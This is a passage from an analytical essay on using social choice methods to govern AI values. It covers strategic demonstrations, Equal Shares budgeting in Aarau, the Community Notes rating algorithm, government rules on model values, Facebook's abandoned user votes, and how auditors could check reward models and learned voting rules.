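People have no incentive to give a false demonstration if they would lose enough by it. Suppose someone's favourite option is worth 10 to her and the next best is worth 7. A false demonstration loses her at least 3, while the system's later choice can gain her at most 10. If the demonstration matters to her more than 3⅓ times as much as that choice, she never gains by lying, whatever rule the system uses. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements "collegial", because people earn a large enough share of the benefits through their own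 work.

The condition is least likely to hold for a very powerful system. In the grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when the demonstration counted about a hundred times as much as the system's later behaviour. When states share a system that could transform their economies, its later behaviour will probably matter far more to them than anything they do while it observes them. They could agree to make false claims expensive, for instance by requiring each state to spend money on whatever it says it values, but a rich state could afford to exaggerate more than a poor one.

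Even honest demonstrations may not reveal enough. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it first. Fickinger and colleagues have the system reward each person only once for each option, so that each person reveals a full ranking by choosing the options in order of preference. Options earn more points when people choose them earlier. Half the time the system then picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks one with a probability proportional to its points. This limits the welfare lost in the worst case, but in this example the system would still choose the middle option only about 30 per cent of the time.

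None of these papers reports that an institution has used its method. Their evidence consists of proofs, small worked examples and simulated grids, and Fickinger and colleagues describe the problems they study as fairly simple. Critch and Russell suggest less ambitious uses than a treaty between nations, such as an office assistant that a team controls jointly or household robots that a family shares. These would be sensible places to start, because a colleague who regrets the agreement can leave it with little harm, while a nation that leaves a treaty could start an arms race.

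## Whether ready methods get adopted

If Critch's argument is right, authorities will find it easier to demand what a method delivers once researchers have shown that it works. Two aggregation methods that recently moved from research into public use can serve as a test. The Method of Equal Shares counts votes on city budgets, and Community Notes selects the corrections that appear under social media posts.

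### Equal Shares and city budgets

Many cities use participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund with part of the city's budget. The usual counting rule funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. A majority that agrees on a few expensive projects can use up all the money this way.

Equal Shares instead gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, which can only pay for projects she voted for. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives an example with 11 voters and €1,100, where each voter controls €100.

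| Project | Cost | Votes | Usual rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike path | €700 | 7 | funded | funded |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 | funded | not funded |
| Park | €250 | 5 | not funded | not funded |
| Playground | €200 | 4 | not funded | funded |
| Children's library | €100 | 3 | not funded | funded |

The usual rule spends the whole budget on the bike path and the gym. Everyone who voted for the gym also voted for the bike path, so the other four voters get nothing. Under Equal Shares, the seven supporters of the bike path pay €100 each and have no money left, so the gym can't be funded. Two supporters of the park still have €100 each, but that isn't enough to pay for it. The playground's four supporters pay €50 each, and three of them then pay €33.33 each for the library.

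When some supporters of a project have less money left than others, the method divides the cost as evenly as it can. A supporter who can afford only half of what the others pay counts as half a vote when the method chooses the next project to fund.

The €100 left over in the example is too little for either remaining project. In other votes, the first calculation leaves enough for another project. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes how the Polish town of Wieliczka dealt with this. The town repeated the calculation with slightly larger imaginary shares until no further project would fit within the real budget. If the winning projects cost more than the real budget, it used the previous result.

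The method also protects small groups. According to *Mathematical guarantees*, a project that costs 5 per cent of the budget is certain to win if at least 5 per cent of voters vote only for it.

### What changed in Aarau, and what did not

Wieliczka and the Swiss city of Aarau both used Equal Shares in 2023. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports the results from Aarau, where 1,703 people divided 50,000 Swiss francs among 33 proposals. Each voter distributed ten points over at least three projects. The usual rule would have funded seven projects. Equal Shares dropped two expensive ones, the third and sixth most popular, and funded twelve cheaper ones instead, for a total of 17. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) adds that every district got some of the money, which would not have happened under the usual rule.

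Evangelos Pournaras advocates the method, and some of his figures should be read with caution. He reports 23.8 per cent more winning projects, which can't be the figure for Aarau alone, where the number more than doubled. He also reports that more citizens preferred the new method, and found it fairer, after voting than before. But 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 the one afterwards, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the experiment.

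In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Pelle Nelissen (2023) recalculated the results of 35 Amsterdam votes using Equal Shares. It did better than the old rule on every measure of fairness he studied, with slightly lower total voter satisfaction. However, people had proposed projects and voted under the old rule, and a new rule might change both. In Aarau, where residents knew in advance that Equal Shares would be used, proposals took up a share of the budget 48.4 per cent smaller on average than proposals elsewhere. The rule may have encouraged people to suggest cheaper projects, though a comparison between different cities can't establish that.

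How Aarau came to choose the method bears most directly on Critch's claim. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* reports that early results from a laboratory experiment directly informed the city's decision. Researchers had a rule and some evidence about how people would react to it, and the city was willing to try it. Researchers and officials seem to have taken the initiative, without any campaign by residents for proportional counting. So having a method ready did lead to its adoption here, but for a small budget and with the city's consent.

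Since 2018, Polish law has required larger cities to hold participatory budgets, but it doesn't require them to count the votes with a proportional method such as Equal Shares. Later users of Equal Shares include Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland, all fairly small places. AGH University's *How to please voters. The Method of Equal Shares* promotes the method as a way to give small projects a chance without enlarging the budget.

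Pournaras blames the slow spread on a vicious circle. Without evidence from real votes, people considered such methods too complex, so cities didn't use them and no evidence appeared. He adds that politicians have learned to exploit majority voting and see any alternative as a threat. Aarau provided some of the missing evidence, but better evidence won't persuade politicians who benefit from majority voting.

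Some voters may also have good reasons to object. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) shows, using data from past elections, that Equal Shares is likely to reject some of the four most popular projects. A mayor would then have to explain why a project with more votes lost to several with fewer. Infrastructure also tends to lose to education, welfare and culture because it costs more. Pournaras suggests building projects such as bike lane networks in stages, but a bridge is useless until it is finished.

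### Community Notes

In January 2021, Twitter began testing Birdwatch, now called Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because under a simple majority vote the larger political camp would control which notes were published.

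In the published design, a helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The system predicts the rating that person *u* gives to note *n* as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous this person tends to be. The software works out f_u and f_n, the positions of the person and the note on a line, from patterns in the ratings. Their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness beyond what people's viewpoints explain. In the original design, a note appeared publicly once i_n reached about 0.4.

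Suppose 80 raters are at +1 on this line and 20 are at −1, μ is 0.2, and everyone is equally generous. Note A gets helpful ratings from 90 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller one, or 74 per cent overall. Note B gets them from 70 per cent of each group.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
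| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

Only note B appears, although note A is more popular. The real calculation also penalises large values of every term. In the original design it penalised i_n five times as heavily as f_n, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints wherever possible. This resembles the group-aware consensus in Anthropic's public constitution experiment, but Community Notes places people along a line instead of sorting them into groups.

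Elon Musk kept the system after buying Twitter, later renamed X, in October 2022, and it became available worldwide that December. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States, which relied on outside organisations, with community notes. Meta said in March that it would start from the algorithm X had published.

Findings differ on how much the notes limit the spread of posts. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a post's reposts fell by about 46 per cent once a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over the post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) studied the system's introduction and found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts. They suggested that notes arrived too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

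The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. Many of the others were probably wrong or unnecessary, but a true note about a divisive claim can also go unpublished because one side refuses to rate it helpful. The rule then withholds a correction on the kind of subject where many people would want one.

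The history of Community Notes only partly supports Critch. There was strong public pressure to limit false information, and a working method gave companies a way to respond. But no law required them to use it, and the platforms' owners had their own reasons to adopt it, since volunteers cost less than professional fact-checkers and are harder to accuse of political bias. Meta had reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false, and it announced that posts with notes would face no such penalty. A ready method can therefore help a company replace a stricter measure with a weaker one.

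The European Commission came closest to making a public demand about the method. In December 2023 it opened an investigation of X, partly to examine whether Community Notes worked well enough against manipulation in the EU. European law requires large platforms to reduce such risks but lets them choose the method.

### What governments demand of a model's values

Critch expected demand for collective control over AI to arise between 2030 and 2050. Governments have already begun to make binding demands about the values AI models express, but these differ from the demand he had in mind.

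| Text | What it requires | Who chose the values |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on "woke AI" (July 2025) | Language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral | The president |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No harmful manipulation, and developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights | EU legislators, drawing on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights |
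| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" | The Communist Party |

None of the three requires a developer to ask the public which values a model should have, or to combine the answers by any rule. In each case, officials or legislators specify the values. In the United States and the EU they have an electoral mandate, which arguably gives the public an indirect choice, but a vote for a president or a parliament covers hundreds of issues and gives very little evidence of how the voter wants a chatbot to answer a question on abortion.

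Some official texts encourage participation. Under the AI Act, EU institutions and member states are to promote voluntary codes of conduct, which may include involving stakeholders in the design of AI systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU and the United States signed in September 2024, more directly obliges governments to seek to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI, "as appropriate". Governments keep wide discretion and don't have to follow what the public says.

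The American order fits poorly with Critch's claim because it turned a demand for neutrality into a condition of government contracts before there was an agreed way to meet it. Jillian Fisher and colleagues had argued in 2025, before the order was issued, that complete political neutrality is impossible for an AI model and that developers can only approximate it. The order's definition of neutrality singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which many people would not consider a neutral choice.

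Feasibility did affect how the government applied the order. Checking that a company has supplied a document is much easier than checking that a model is neutral, and the order allows companies to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office set a minimum that is mostly documentation, such as a usage policy and a model card, plus a way for users to report problems.

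Compliance with China's rules is easier to test. A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, required providers to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Officials could write this test because they had already decided what counted as acceptable. Before anyone could test whether a model reflects the public's values, they would have to establish what those values are.

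Critch himself considers the EU's data protection regulation valuable, despite its flaws, because legislators can now amend it without first settling whether to regulate companies' use of data at all. The regulation gave people a right to have their data erased before there were reliable ways to remove one person's data from a trained model, and researchers are still looking for them. Legislators evidently sometimes act before the methods exist, so a ready method may matter less for whether a demand becomes law than for how strictly anyone can enforce it.

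The public demand for a say is also less clear than the demand for regulation. Kris Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) cites a finding that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. It also cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts more than the government or the industry to set limits on AI. Someone who wants experts to write the rules isn't asking for a vote on them. But the paper also lists public consultations on AI in Utah, California and Snohomish County, Washington, which show that some people want to take part when invited.

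It is too early to reject Critch's forecast, which concerns a period beginning in 2030. But the record up to 2026 shows that governments can respond to public concern about a model's values by choosing the values themselves, without any social choice method.

### Is social choice what holds things up?

Paul Christiano had doubts about Critch's essay because people already have institutions for settling their differences, so it wasn't obvious to him that they need new voting algorithms. If developers learn to make AI systems that reliably serve their users, he argued, firms and governments can use them as they use other tools, and systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and elections on their behalf. He also doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve existing institutions. Another reader of the essay was much more optimistic than Critch about how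 well ordinary governance would cope.

Critch replied that giving every person a powerful and obedient assistant doesn't make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He thinks an AI system has to fit into society, which means outsiders must be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing, and the resulting instability and competition will raise the risk of catastrophe.

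This answers part of Christiano's argument. Existing institutions depend on people being able to see roughly what others are doing, and many fast AI systems would make that harder. But the reply supports transparency at least as much as social choice, because a legislature that can't tell what a system is doing would gain little from a better way of voting on what the system should do. Critch himself expected interpretability research to narrow the gap between what policymakers want and what technologists agree is possible.

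Another commenter pointed out that researchers can't know in advance whether AI systems will need special rules for coordination, and that few people were looking into it. That is a good reason for some research, but it doesn't establish Critch's stronger view, which Christiano had questioned, that this work matters more than most other technical research.

Another objection is that power matters more than voting rules. The Carnegie Endowment surveyed projects on AI and democracy and found the field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". It concluded that projects led by policymakers or technology companies tend to have larger and quicker effects because they have more money and capacity to innovate. Both precedents fit this pattern. Equal Shares spread where a city council was willing to use it, and Community Notes spread because the owners of two companies wanted it.

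The voting rule still matters once someone with power has agreed to a vote, as the results in Aarau show. But whoever can choose the rule can usually also choose the questions, the voters and whether to obey the result. A commenter on Critch's essay warned that if people express their wishes through a small number of AI systems, anyone who takes control of those systems gains enormous power, however fair the rule for combining the wishes.

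### Consultation without control

The most cynical explanation for adoption is that consultation helps companies keep control. Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, made the classic version of this argument in 1969, when she arranged kinds of participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism if nothing guarantees that those in charge will act on what they hear. By that standard, the surveys that developers have run on their models' rules are tokenism, even if staff sincerely want to learn from them.

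Rose, who worked on public consultation at Meta, concedes that early efforts on AI were "easily siloed away from core governance". He argues that companies and governments should make participation routine, which he expects to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". A critic could quote that sentence in support of the objection, since a company that consults people to get them to accept its product has little reason to ask whether they want it at all.

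From 2009 Facebook went further than consultation by letting users vote on changes to its policies. It promised to follow the result if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on changes that included abolishing the votes. About 670,000 people voted, and 88 per cent opposed the changes. But Facebook had about a billion users, so some 300 million had to vote for the result to be binding. Facebook treated the result as advisory and ended the system.

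Counting those votes required no new research. The company had chosen a threshold that made a binding result almost impossible, and it could abolish the process when it became inconvenient. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies will share control once they have a suitable method. It is weaker evidence against Critch's argument, because he relies on outside pressure to turn a demand into a standard.

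Refusing all consultation would leave companies with the same power and less information about what people think. A better response is to ask for what Facebook's users lacked, such as a realistic turnout threshold and a rule that the company can't change alone. A legislator could require both using existing methods, but would then need a way to check whether the company had complied.

### What an auditor could check

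Critch compares AI companies with drug companies, which must undergo outside audits of how they handle viruses rather than simply being trusted to follow their own safety rules. An auditor of a collective decision would have to check several stages, and the early ones are much easier to verify than the later ones.

When the ballots and the rule are public, anyone can repeat the count. Nelissen did something similar when he recalculated the votes in Amsterdam under a different rule. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can test the results. A developer that held a vote on principles could remove the voters' names and let an auditor repeat the count. This would show whether the count was correct, but not whether the voters were real or the questions were fair.

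The next stage is the reward model. An auditor could look for pairs of new answers where it contradicts a unanimous group of raters. If she tests 3,000 randomly chosen pairs on which all the raters agree and finds no contradictions, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent. A higher rate would have produced at least one contradiction more than 95 per cent of the time. The result applies only to pairs like the ones she sampled, so she has to test again if users start asking about a new subject.

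It is harder to check that a model follows its declared rule and not another. Suppose a developer claims to use Copeland's rule, but the model actually follows the Borda count. If the two rules choose the same answer in 95 per cent of test cases, the model will appear 95 per cent accurate. Only the other 5 per cent can show which of the two rules the model follows, so an auditor should build her test around such cases. This mistake could easily happen. An and Du describe early experiments in which neural networks trained to predict the winners of other rules often behaved like the Borda count.

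A network trained to imitate a voting rule may violate the principles that justify the rule, even if it nearly always picks the same winner. Levin Hornischer and Zoi Terzopoulou tested this in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*. An and Du report that the networks in that study imitated the results of voting rules accurately but often violated the rules' defining conditions when the electorate changed. Adding training examples illustrating a condition didn't reliably fix the problem. Many of these conditions matter only for unusual sets of ballots, which a network may never see in training. Training the networks directly to satisfy the conditions worked better, but it produced new rules that could differ considerably from familiar ones.

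A mathematical proof would be stronger than any number of tests. Researchers can prove that a trained auction network gives bidders no reason to lie, but only in restricted settings and only for the range of bids checked. An and Du list similar proofs for learned voting rules and for the training of language models as open problems. They also ask whether researchers can reliably extract a readable description of the rule from a trained network, so that people could debate it as they debate ordinary voting rules.

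For simple reward models, a regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a rule whose properties are already proven. Nasipuri and colleagues point to a version of Copeland's rule for models that score answers by a weighted sum of features. The rule comes from the same work that exposed the failures of standard training. It never contradicts a unanimous preference, and it follows the majority on every pair of answers whenever the majorities form a ranking that such a model can represent. An auditor would only have to confirm that the developer ran the calculation on the right data. The proof doesn't cover commercial reward models, which are far more complex.

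The last stage is the chatbot itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that a reward model can have good properties that the trained chatbot lacks. Suppose the reward model correctly scores answer A 0.41 above answer B, but the original chatbot gave B nine times out of ten. With light training (β = 1 in the earlier formula), the probability of A rises only from 10 to 14 per cent. Users still get B 86 per cent of the time, even though the reward model matches the vote. The auditor therefore has to sample the chatbot's answers after every update.

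She would also need legal access to the developer's records. The AI Act already gives regulators some access by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for" and supply this to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer could truthfully answer that its model optimises a reward learned from human feedback, without stating the voting rule. To identify the rule, the office would have to ask who the raters were, how the developer chose the answers they compared, whether it reduced their judgements to majority labels, and which loss function it used.
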